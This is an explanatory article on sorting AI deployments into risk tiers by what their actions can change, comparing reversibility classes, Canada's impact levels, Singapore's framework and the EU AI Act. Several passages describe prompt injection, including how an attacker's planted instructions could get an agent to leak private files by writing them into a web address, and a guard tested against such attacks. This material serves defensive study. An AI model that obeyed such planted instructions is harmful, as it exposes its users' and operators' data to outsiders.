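# Classifying AI deployments by what their actions can change

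## The basic terms, and what it means for a tier to predict harm

An AI deployment is an AI model at work in a particular setting, with its own tools, permissions, users and human checks. Companies and regulators sort deployments into classes because they cannot scrutinize them all equally. The class then determines whether a system needs extra testing, needs a person's approval at each step, or is banned. Some recent proposals sort deployments into consequence tiers by what their actions can directly change: only text, things that someone can undo, money, or other people's systems. The two main alternatives are the European Union's AI Act, which sorts by the purpose a provider intends for the system, and scales of autonomy, which sort by the human's role. Anyone who uses such a classification assumes that its classes differ in danger.

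### One model in three deployments

Suppose a company's accounts department uses the same large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, in different deployments. In the first, the model is a chatbot. A clerk pastes in a supplier's e-mail, the model drafts a reply, and the clerk decides what to do with it. This deployment is text-only, meaning it returns text or images to a person and has no tools that change anything else. The draft may contain a wrong bank account number, but no money moves until the clerk makes a payment.

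In the second deployment, the model can read the department's mailbox using a tool. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) defines a tool as a function that an agent can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself. The model writes a request, such as a search for every message from one supplier, and ordinary software around the model runs the search and returns the result as text. The tool also needs permission to access the mailbox. Google offers one permission for viewing Gmail messages, another for sending them, and a much broader one that includes permanently deleting mail without first moving it to the trash. With only the viewing permission, the assistant cannot send mail, whatever the model writes.

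In the third deployment the model can also send mail and pay invoices. Most people would now call it an agent, though the word's meaning varies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for a system that runs in a loop: it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. By that definition, a mailbox assistant that searches, reads and searches again is an agent, even though it can't change anything. So knowing that a system is an agent isn't enough to know what it can do to the world. Developers often connect a model to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to files, databases and other outside systems.

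### Action space and autonomy

A deployment's action space is the set of actions it can take, and its tools and their permissions determine that set. Its autonomy is how much it does between points of human involvement. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents, draws the same distinction.

Action space and autonomy can vary independently. The invoice agent may be able to pay any supplier while a clerk has to approve every payment, which gives it a large action space and little autonomy. Removing the approval step increases its autonomy but doesn't change its action space. The mailbox reader may work through ten thousand messages overnight without asking anyone and still be unable to alter any of them. Stein points out that autonomy comes from how someone configures a system, and gives the example of the coding agent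 Claude Code, which a user can set to carry out many steps from a single prompt.

Operators can be wrong about the action space. For example, an operator may want an assistant that drafts replies but never sends them, yet Google's permission for managing drafts also covers sending. If the operator doesn't know this, the declared action space (what the operator believes the deployment can reach) is smaller than the actual one.

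Each way of sorting comes down to a question:

- Consequence tiers: what can the deployment change?
- The EU AI Act: what is it for?
- Autonomy levels, such as the five in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025): how much does a human do?

Deployments with the same purpose can differ in what their actions can change. A chatbot that drafts replies to suppliers' mail and an agent that sends its own replies are both meant to handle that mail, but only the agent can change anything outside the conversation.

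### Expected harm and lift

Harm here means realised harm, a consequence that a real party suffered. A researcher who shows that a hostile e-mail could trick the invoice agent has found a weakness, but nobody has been harmed yet. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

A tier predicts harm if knowing the tier improves a guess about how much harm will follow. Insurers have long split such a guess into three factors, and the split works just as well for a tier:

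expected harm = exposure × probability of harm × average severity

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, counted in actions, sessions or deployments. Probability is the chance of harm per unit of exposure, and severity is the average size of the harm when harm occurs. If an agent makes 100,000 payments, one in a thousand goes wrong and each failure costs $21,000 on average, the expected harm is $2.1 million.

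Tiers can be compared by their lift, which is a tier's share of all harm divided by its share of all exposure. A lift of 1 means that the tier's deployments cause as much harm per unit of exposure as the average deployment. If every tier has a lift near 1, the classification does not predict harm. The figures below are invented.

| Tier | Tasks | Incidents | Incidents per 100,000 tasks | Average loss | Total loss | Lift by incidents | Lift by loss |
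|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 9,000,000 | 540 | 6 | $1,000 | $540,000 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Reversible changes | 900,000 | 360 | 40 | $1,000 | $360,000 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Payments | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | $21,000 | $2,100,000 | 10 | 70 |

Text-only systems have the lowest incident rate per task of the three tiers. They still account for 54% of all incidents because they handle 90% of the tasks, so a ranking by incident count alone would put them first. Systems that make payments produce 10% of the incidents from 1% of the tasks.

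Road safety provides a real example of the missing denominator. In 2022 NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, released its first crash reports sorted by level of automation, including 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. It warned that the data could not be used to compare manufacturers' safety, because manufacturers had not reported how many vehicles they had on the road or how far those had driven. California does collect mileage, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to turn counts into rates. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the monthly count of incidents was roughly flat while incidents per million autonomous miles gradually fell. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it is weak evidence that the cars got safer, but it does show how a count and a rate can follow different trends.

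A denominator doesn't correct for differences in reporting. Abraham and colleagues point out that a raw count also depends on how readily people notice and report an incident. In their data, the incidents that reached the media correlated only weakly (0.123) with the collisions that companies had to report to the state. Across consequence tiers, this bias probably makes incident collections understate text-only harm more than harm from payments. A wrong payment shows up on a bank statement, but a person who followed bad advice from a chatbot may never connect the advice to the result.

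Some of the harm in a tier might have happened without AI, since clerks also pay wrong invoices. A payments tier could therefore have a high lift only because payments are risky with or without AI. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, defines incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss in a stated baseline without it, which can be negative.

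### How often and how bad

Lift by loss combines two predictions that are worth keeping separate: how often something goes wrong, and how much is lost when it does. In the invented table, text-only tasks and reversible changes have the same average loss and differ only in how often they go wrong. Payments go wrong 2.5 times as often as reversible changes, and their average loss is 21 times as large.

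Consequence tiers probably predict the severity of harm better than its frequency. An agent cannot directly lose money that it has no means of moving, so its action space limits the damage it can do. Giving a model a payment tool does not raise its error rate by making it misread invoices more often, though attackers may well try harder against an agent that can pay them, which could make harm more frequent. Autonomy is more obviously linked to frequency, because each human check is a chance to stop a mistake.

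*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) approximates expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times the severity given harm, times the blast radius, meaning the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within the action's reach. Severity is lower when someone is more likely to detect the problem in time and then remedy it. If an accounts department spots 80% of wrong payments in time and recovers half of those, it undoes 40% of the damage and 60% remains. Even a reversible action can therefore cause lasting harm, as when nobody notices that a restorable file has been deleted. A capable attacker will also hide the traces and try to outpace the repair, so recovery becomes less likely in the cases where the damage is largest. Multiplying the averages of the factors will then underestimate expected harm.

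Average harm per task can also hide the worst case. If each payment task carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a $10 million loss, that risk adds only a dollar per task to the expected harm, and a record of 100,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of containing no such loss. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with automated driving, where demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. Evidence about ordinary incidents comes sooner, but it is little help in estimating the risk of disasters.

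Linked failures make this worse. *R-BED* notes that expected losses add up across deployments whether or not the deployments are related, but this addition holds only for the average. If one widely used model accepts the same forged invoice at a hundred companies, the companies all lose money in the same week.

### Per action and per deployment

The unit of exposure can change the ranking. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) treats every side effect, such as a refund or a legal e-mail, as a separate small exposure that must be priced before the agent may proceed. That suits software that has to allow or block one action at a time, but a regulator usually classifies a whole deployment, which may take millions of actions.

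Suppose a mailbox reader opens a million messages a month, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and an invoice agent makes a thousand payments a month, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Each payment is a hundred times as likely to cause harm as each opened message. But if the failures are independent, the mailbox reader has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once in the month, compared with about 10% for the invoice agent. Both rankings are correct, but one measures risk per action and the other measures risk per month, so a claim that some tier "has more incidents" is meaningless without a unit.

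The danger of a deployment can depend on how its tools combine. A post on the protocol's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of a tool that searches e-mail, whose safety depends on what else the agent has. The post borrows the "lethal trifecta" of the software developer Simon Willison: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions that an attacker has planted in a message. The mailbox reader already has the first two parts of the trifecta, since any stranger can write to the accounts department. If it can also send mail, an attacker's message can induce it to forward the department's files. A scheme that rates each tool separately and gives the deployment the highest rating can miss this danger.

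### Why a poor predictor of frequency can still be useful

If payments in the invented table went wrong as rarely as text-only tasks, 6 times in 100,000, the difference in tier would no longer predict how often harm occurs. The expected loss would still be $1.26 per payment task and 6 cents per text-only task. A check that costs 20 cents a task and halves the expected loss would save 63 cents on a payment and 3 cents on a text-only task, so the difference in severity alone would make the check worth its cost for payments but not for text-only tasks.

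The tier also narrows down which safeguards can work. Backups can restore files but can't recover a payment that has left the bank. A spending limit caps the damage from payments, however often the model errs. How often it errs still matters for other decisions, such as how many reviewers to hire or what premium to charge.

Safeguards distort the evidence on whether a tier predicts harm. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, scores its IT requests partly on severity and reversibility. Its agent handles password resets without an engineer and does not touch production deployments. Dayos would therefore have no agent incidents in the top tier, because the agent never acts there. Milder safeguards have a similar but smaller effect. If operators guard payments closely and leave drafts alone, the two tiers may have similar harm rates even though unguarded payments would have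 done far more damage. A fair test has to compare deployments under similar safeguards, or at least record which safeguards each one had.

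## Schemes that tier AI systems by what their actions can change

Schemes of this kind usually start from a ladder. The lowest rung holds actions that only read or write text, and the highest holds actions that nobody can take back. For an accounts department's agent, a common version looks like this:

| Rung | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read or write text | Search the mailbox, draft a reply | The agent acts alone |
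| Reversible change | Move an invoice to another folder | The agent acts and keeps a log |
| External or financial action | Send an e-mail, pay a supplier | A person reviews it, or a limit caps the number |
| Irreversible action | Permanently delete the mail archive | A person approves each one |

MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, publishes a four-tier scheme that lets an agent read freely and make reversible changes as long as it logs them. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has three tiers, in which the agent acts alone, acts and tells the operator, or waits for approval. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway that every action must pass through, so the tiers apply even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

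### The argument for the ladder

A language model only produces text, so its mistakes do direct damage only if something acts on that text, as a tool does in an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. The same model could run both, but only the second can lose the money without a person making the trade.

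The ladder is also practical. An operator can list an agent's tools and permissions before anyone uses it, whereas measuring its error rate takes a record of use. (The list may be wrong, but at least it exists on the first day.)

The argument covers only direct damage, though. If a client follows a bad recommendation, the client loses as much as if the agent had placed the trade. Whether text belongs on the bottom rung depends on how often people catch bad advice, which the ladder leaves out.

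The rungs also measure different things. "Reversible" describes whether someone can restore the earlier state, "external" who owns the system, and "financial" what is at stake. Changing an entry in a customer's calendar is external but easy to reverse, while wiping the company's own backups is internal but permanent. Whoever designs the ladder has to decide which property counts for more, and the more detailed schemes differ mostly in how they decide.

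### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government began grading automated decisions by their consequences in 2019, well before today's agents. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must assess any system that makes or helps to make an administrative decision, such as whether to grant someone a benefit. The 2023 text has four levels:

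| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | May be automatic | Nobody |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | May be automatic | Nobody |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

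The level descriptions refer to reversibility and duration, but a system's score on a questionnaire determines its level. The October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and each level covers a quarter of the percentage scale. Reversibility and duration come up among 20 questions about impact, which are worth 52 points, while the 16 questions about data are worth 55. A system that scored the maximum on every impact question and nothing elsewhere would have 31% of the points, which is Level II. Any real system would score some points elsewhere, but an irreversible effect doesn't guarantee a high level.

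Safeguards can also lower the score. A department that earns at least 80% of the separate mitigation points gets a 15% deduction, enough to move a project with 80% of the risk points from Level IV to Level III. The deduction makes the level harder to use as a predictor, because the level then reflects both what the system could do and the department's safeguards.

The official descriptions of the levels have become closer to the questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat used to explain the levels by reversibility and expected duration alone, and the current tool adds the system's context and the risk of its data. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed adding both to the definitions of the levels. A broad score like this may well predict harm better than reversibility does, but nobody could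 tell from the level alone which factor made the difference.

### Where an agent can act

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade what they call efficacy, an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. They combine the size of the agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in:

| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained effects | Intermediate effects | Comprehensive effects |
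|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and an operator can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects directly. Constrained effects are local and temporary, intermediate effects are substantial and lasting, and comprehensive effects approach full control. An agent that can only observe scores zero in every environment because it has no direct causal influence.

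This version doesn't automatically rank text output lowest. An adviser whose recommendations people carry out works in a mediated environment, so it could score as high as E.4, above a robot with a few minor actions, which scores E.3. The invoice agent is harder to place because its payments aren't simulated, no person carries them out, and the agent touches nothing tangible. Much of what current agents do is hard to place for the same reason.

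Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention a possible measure of impact called empowerment, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive. It seems a poor measure of harm, because an agent that wires money to a stranger and never sees the account again has done damage with little effect on its own future inputs. They present the matrix as a heuristic for use in advance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added to it.

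Singapore's framework handles the invoice agent better because it takes into account whose systems the agent can reach. IMDA distinguishes between sandboxes (closed-off environments that can't affect any other system), the organisation's internal systems, and external systems. For each, it separates agents that can only read from those that can also write. Paying a supplier through a bank's interface is external write access, and updating the company's own ledger is internal write access.

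IMDA lists the six combinations among the factors an organisation should weigh, along with the sensitivity of the data and how much error the work can tolerate. It doesn't rank the combinations or turn them into numbered tiers. External access increases both the possible damage (the agent could leak data or overload someone else's service) and the likelihood of trouble (outside content may carry an attacker's instructions). So even read access to the web is riskier than read access to a well-kept internal database.

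The grid works less well for agents that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and browser. As IMDA notes, such an agent can do anything a person can do with the same equipment. An operator therefore learns almost nothing from a list of its tools, and the useful limits are on which accounts it can log in to and what those accounts are allowed to do.

IMDA also takes a broad view of reversibility. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting it booked wrongly, but a mistaken sale or contract may create obligations that remain after someone corrects the database. The framework recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, sends communications or makes payments.

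### Letting the worst factor decide

Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* assigns AI systems to three levels by their actions, data, influence on decisions and exposure to outsiders. A typical Low system only searches and summarises, handles low-risk data and has no external users. Features of High systems include tool calls that affect sensitive data, unsupervised work across the university's main records, and actions that are hard to reverse. The scheme also classes admissions screening and medical diagnosis aids as High when they handle sensitive data, although they may return only a score or a suggestion.

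Stanford separately sorts agents by whom they serve. It associates personal assistants mainly with data leaks, internal workflow agents with privileged actions at scale, and public-facing agents with legal and reputational problems. Only the risk from internal workflow agents is mainly about what the agent can change.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Four closely match the ladder: action authority, system reach, blast radius and reversibility. The other eight are autonomy, decision scope, temporal coupling (whether actions feed into later ones), memory persistence, control over other agents, data sensitivity, aggregation risk and the number of ways data can get out. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the system in the high-risk tier.

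This is the opposite of Canada's method, in which points from harmless answers can dilute a serious one. Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their rule is too restrictive and reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. This argument is reasonable if a 3 on any dimension is enough to cause serious harm, but it's much less convincing for persistence, where long-term memory alone earns a 3.

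The framework also averages the twelve scores, but the average never changes the outcome. A system is low-risk only if every score is 1. A single score of 2 makes it at least medium-risk, and a single 3 makes it high-risk. In the worked examples, none of the seven types of agent is low-risk, not even a tool that suggests the next line of code. Four are high-risk and three are medium-risk.

A particularly odd pair of examples puts a decision-support system that only advises people in the high tier, because it handles regulated data, and an agent that executes purchases and payments in the medium tier. That agent receives a 1 for action authority, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". The rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, so a payment agent with that authority belongs in the high tier. If the framework's designers can score the central dimension this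 way, other users will probably struggle with it too.

### The five Reversibility Classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) concentrates on one property and defines it much more carefully. It classifies individual tool calls by what the principal, the person or system whose authority counts, could restore or make good afterwards.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
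|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical things | Ask each time |
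| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the consequence; includes disclosure and unrecoverable destruction | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Exact restoration, the standard for R1, has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or a copy made before the action. The principal must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log with the old and new numbers from an agent's change to a supplier's bank details may meet the first condition, but it doesn't give anyone permission to change them back or rule out a payment in the meantime.

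Deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message, because the recipients may already have read it. A change that merely triggers a notification keeps the class it would have without one, so moving a meeting could stay R1 even though the calendar automatically e-mails an outside guest. This rule fits poorly with the third condition, and Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. Except for disclosures, operators may lower a call's class if they document why their setup makes recovery easier.

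When a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. A tool that saves a report and also mails a copy to a customer is R4. A tool that can do harmless or destructive things depending on the request starts in the class of its broadest effect, and an explicit rule can then lower the class for a narrowly defined safe request. A database command isn't necessarily safe because it begins with SELECT, the word that normally starts a read, since it may call a function that changes data.

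The classifier raises unrecognised calls to R4. In Canada's questionnaire, departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which lowers the level instead.

Five real tools from the scheme's accompanying registry illustrate the classes. The first, second and fourth belong to Git, a program that records versions of files, and the other two work on a small database.

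| Call | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `git_diff_staged`: show the changes selected for the next version | R0 | It only reads |
| `git_commit`: record those changes as a new version | R1 | A standard command takes the project back to the previous version |
| `create_table`: add a table to the database | R2 | Deleting the table can leave an empty internal table behind |
| `git_reset`: clear the selection of changes | R3 | Selecting a file again may pick up a newer version than the one selected before |
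| `write_query`: change data in the database | R4 | The change is final before the call returns, so there is nothing left to roll back |

The class in the last row depends on the deployment. If the operator saves the old values before the call and has a tested way to restore them, the same call can qualify as R1. The scheme requires confirmation that the copy exists before the agent acts. If the copy fails, the call reverts to R4. Classifying a tool therefore requires knowing its setup as well as its name.

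Restoring an earlier state can do harm if someone has worked on the data since. Suppose an agent creates a table by mistake and a colleague then adds a row to it. Deleting the table returns the database to its state before the agent acted, but it also deletes the colleague's row. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this case and suggest that the undo procedure should check for later changes and let a person decide what to do if it finds any.

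The classes help predict how much harm remains after a mistake. They assume that a call succeeds as requested, so on their own they don't predict how often a tool malfunctions or a model picks the wrong tool.

### Reversibility is not severity

A scheme that used only reversibility would guard against an agent e-mailing last week's lunch menu to a supplier but let it change the payment date on 10,000 invoices. The e-mail is harmless, but it is a disclosure and therefore R4. The invoice change is R1 until an outsider sees or acts on it, because the accounts system keeps the old dates and the department can restore them. Yet if nobody notices the change for two weeks, thousands of suppliers go unpaid.

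Waghmare and Sufi state that their classes don't replace an assessment of severity. tianpan.co's *The Write Side of the Agent* (2026), a blog post about designing agents, similarly argues that reversibility and blast radius should together decide what approval an action needs. It would also treat a change differently if the agent's confidence were 0.90 rather than 0.55, which accounts for likelihood if the confidence estimates are accurate.

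*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends basing tiers for the most advanced AI models on expected harm, quantifying likelihood and severity where possible. In its example, an 85% chance of minor harm or a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm or a 5% chance of serious harm might be unacceptable. Reversibility affects such a calculation only by changing how much harm remains after recovery.

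Reversibility is still worth assessing separately from severity, because operators can assess it when they set up the agent. They know then whether the agent can recall an e-mail, but not how severe the effects of sending it would be, since that depends on what it contains and who reads it. An operator who can estimate severity should use that estimate, but the operator of a general-purpose tool may know only whether its actions can be undone.

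Dayos, the company in IMDA's case study, combined the two when it scored its IT requests, and also considered whether a person could realistically review each step. It put password resets in the lowest tier, which covers 60% of its tickets and needs no engineer. Under the Reversibility Classes, a password reset would probably be R3, because it changes credentials, and would need approval each time. The two schemes therefore conflict on one of the most common IT requests. Dayos's choice looks sensible for an ordinary employee who has asked for the reset and confirms it, but much less so for an administrator's account.

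### Should the riskiest action set the tier?

The argument for letting the highest tier govern the whole deployment is that a deployment that can do one very dangerous thing is dangerous, even if it mostly does harmless ones. This argument is strong when deciding who must approve the system, how much testing it needs or whether it should have a kill switch. Liu and colleagues extend the rule to groups of agents by assigning each group the highest tier among its members.

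The rule works badly for deciding when a person must approve something. AWS warns that uniform oversight either slows every routine action or lets consequential ones go unchecked. If the invoice agent runs 19 searches for every payment and a clerk must approve all 20 actions, the clerk will soon approve them without looking. Dayos avoids this by tiering requests. A single agent handles password resets alone, proposes fixes for failed connections, which an engineer must approve, and leaves other requests to people. The middle tier covers 30% of tickets, and the last covers 10%.

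A highest-tier rule also tends to fill the top tier. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools, of which 62% are R0 and 21% are R4. An agent with ten tools picked at random from it would have about a 91% chance of including at least one R4 tool. This figure is only a rough guide, because operators don't pick tools at random and the labels are drafts that a reviewer often disagreed with. A top tier that includes nearly every agent doesn't show which agents to worry about. If 80% of all use falls in the top tier, for example, that tier's lift can't exceed 1.25, because its share of the harm can't exceed 100%.

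The rule can also hide a real difference. In the invented figures used earlier, payments went wrong 100 times in 100,000 and text-only tasks 6 times. If searches fail as rarely as text-only tasks, an agent that makes 19 searches per payment has about 11 incidents per 100,000 actions. Comparing whole deployments per action would show a modest difference between this agent and a chatbot. Tiering by action would also show that the agent's payments are more than 16 times as likely to go wrong as its searches.

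### When harmless actions combine

Both ways of tiering can miss a combination like the lethal trifecta, even when the agent has no tool for sending mail. Suppose an agent has one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages. Each call alone seems to be R0. But the agent fetches a page by sending a web address to someone else's server, and an attacker's instructions can get it to write a file's contents into that address. Together the two calls disclose the file, which is R4, but taking the maximum of their individual classes would give R0.

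Waghmare and Sufi deal with this by tracking the session. Once the agent has read data, their guard raises to R4 any later call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved every destination in advance. They tested the guard on recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could trace it to a particular action. The guard would have stopped to ask about that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that separates reads from writes would have done so in 18.

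Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. However, all 11 additional catches came from treating web retrieval as a way data could leave. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, the guard caught 18, the same as the simpler rule. The result is good evidence for monitoring web retrieval, but little evidence about other combinations.

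Errors can also build on each other without an attacker. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Each order looks routine if the figure is assumed to be correct. Small actions can also add up. If refunds below $100 need no approval, a thousand mistaken refunds of $50 cost $50,000 without anyone approving them. A cap on the daily total would stop this, unlike a better tier for the individual refund.

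ARC's dimensions include temporal coupling and aggregation risk, so a careful assessor can record such dangers, but the assessor fills in the form before the agent starts work and so has to foresee them. For attacks, IMDA points to taint tracing, which maps every route by which untrusted data could move through the system. This takes more work than reviewing a list of tools, but it examines the connections between the tools, where this kind of danger arises.

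### Grading information by the decision that rests on it

Medical-device regulators start from the other end. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a framework for software that is itself a medical device. Much of this software only provides information, so a ladder of actions would put nearly all of it on the bottom rung. The IMDRF instead grades the information by how much the medical decision depends on it and how serious the patient's condition is:

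| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact. A program that analyses brain scans to guide the treatment of acute stroke belongs there, because doctors have little time to check its output and the wrong treatment can kill. The program may have no tools and change only the text on a screen. A program that guided treatment of a minor condition in the same way would be Category II.

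Canada's directive similarly covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when only part of an administrative decision is automated. A program that only recommends refusing a benefit is therefore graded by how the refusal would affect the applicant.

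In the ladder, a person who reads the output counts as a barrier between an error and the harm it could cause, but the IMDRF assumes that an error may well get through, especially when the decision is urgent or the software supplies the diagnosis. How often people stop such errors is an empirical question, and the rate surely differs between a radiologist with a second scan to compare and a worried person asking a chatbot at night.

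Grading by the decision works only if someone knows what the decision is. This is feasible for stroke software because its manufacturer states what it is for. A general-purpose chatbot may help with a dinner recipe and a drug dose in the same conversation, so there is no single decision to grade. But its tools are the same in both cases, so an operator can list them without knowing what anyone will ask.

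## The EU AI Act, which sorts by intended purpose

A general-purpose chatbot has no single decision to grade, but the company that sells it can at least say what it is for, and the European Union's AI Act relies on that statement. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it to use under their own name.

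The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. This is close to expected harm per unit of exposure, but providers don't have to calculate it to classify a system. Instead, they check whether the system has a use that legislators have already judged dangerous enough.

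### Four categories, and separate rules for models

| Category | What belongs there | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Nine practices, such as social scoring | A ban | February 2025 (the newest ban: December 2026) |
| High-risk systems | Systems that meet the test in Article 6 | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties | December 2027 or August 2028 |
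| Transparency duties | Systems that interact with people or generate content | Disclosure that AI is involved | August 2026 |
| Everything else | All other AI systems | Only a general duty to support staff's understanding of AI | February 2025 |

The categories can overlap. A recruitment system that chats with applicants has transparency duties as well as the duties of a high-risk system.

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibitions. The newest, in force since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Such a system may do nothing except return an image to its user, so a ladder of actions would put it on the bottom rung.

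This ban depends on what a system can do as well as on its intended purpose. It covers a provider who never meant its system to produce such images if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider hasn't taken adequate precautions.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents. These rules bind the company that makes the model, whatever anyone later builds with it, and add duties if the model has "systemic risk". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a model is in that group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations or if the Commission designates it.

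### The two routes to high-risk status

"High-risk" is a legal term for a system that Article 6 covers, and there are two routes into the class.

The first covers products that EU safety law already regulates. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must also need an independent safety assessment before anyone can sell it. An AI component of a surgical robot is a typical example.

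In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to narrow the meaning of "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. A component that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception is in effect a consequence test, since it depends on what happens when the component fails.

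The second route is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system qualifies by this route only if it has one of the listed uses, such as scoring exams or assessing a person's creditworthiness.

### The exemption for minor tasks

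A provider can exempt an Annex III system under Article 6(3) if it meets one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, illustrate each of them:

| Condition | Likely exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling visa documents "useful" or "less useful" |
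| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting departures from earlier decisions | Checking officials' past eligibility decisions for quality assurance | Doing so while evaluating the personal characteristics of the people who decide |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

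The third example in the right-hand column is high-risk because it profiles people, meaning it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things about them such as their work performance, health or reliability. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, however minor its task. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it needn't involve any judgement about them.

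Article 6(3) describes the exemption as covering systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but according to the European Commission, nobody assesses that risk separately. A system that meets one of the article's conditions is exempt even if some risk remains. The conditions mostly concern how much the system influences a decision, so the Act uses influence as a proxy for harm. The medical-device categories also grade software by its influence on a decision, but they use four levels, while the Act has only a yes or no.

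Providers assess for themselves whether a system is exempt. They must document their reasons and register the exempt system in an EU database, and authorities can penalise a provider who misclassifies a system to escape the rules.

### How the draft guidelines read "intended purpose"

The draft guidelines try to stop providers from avoiding high-risk status simply by adding a sentence to the terms of service. When a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use doesn't help if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. Limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's material.

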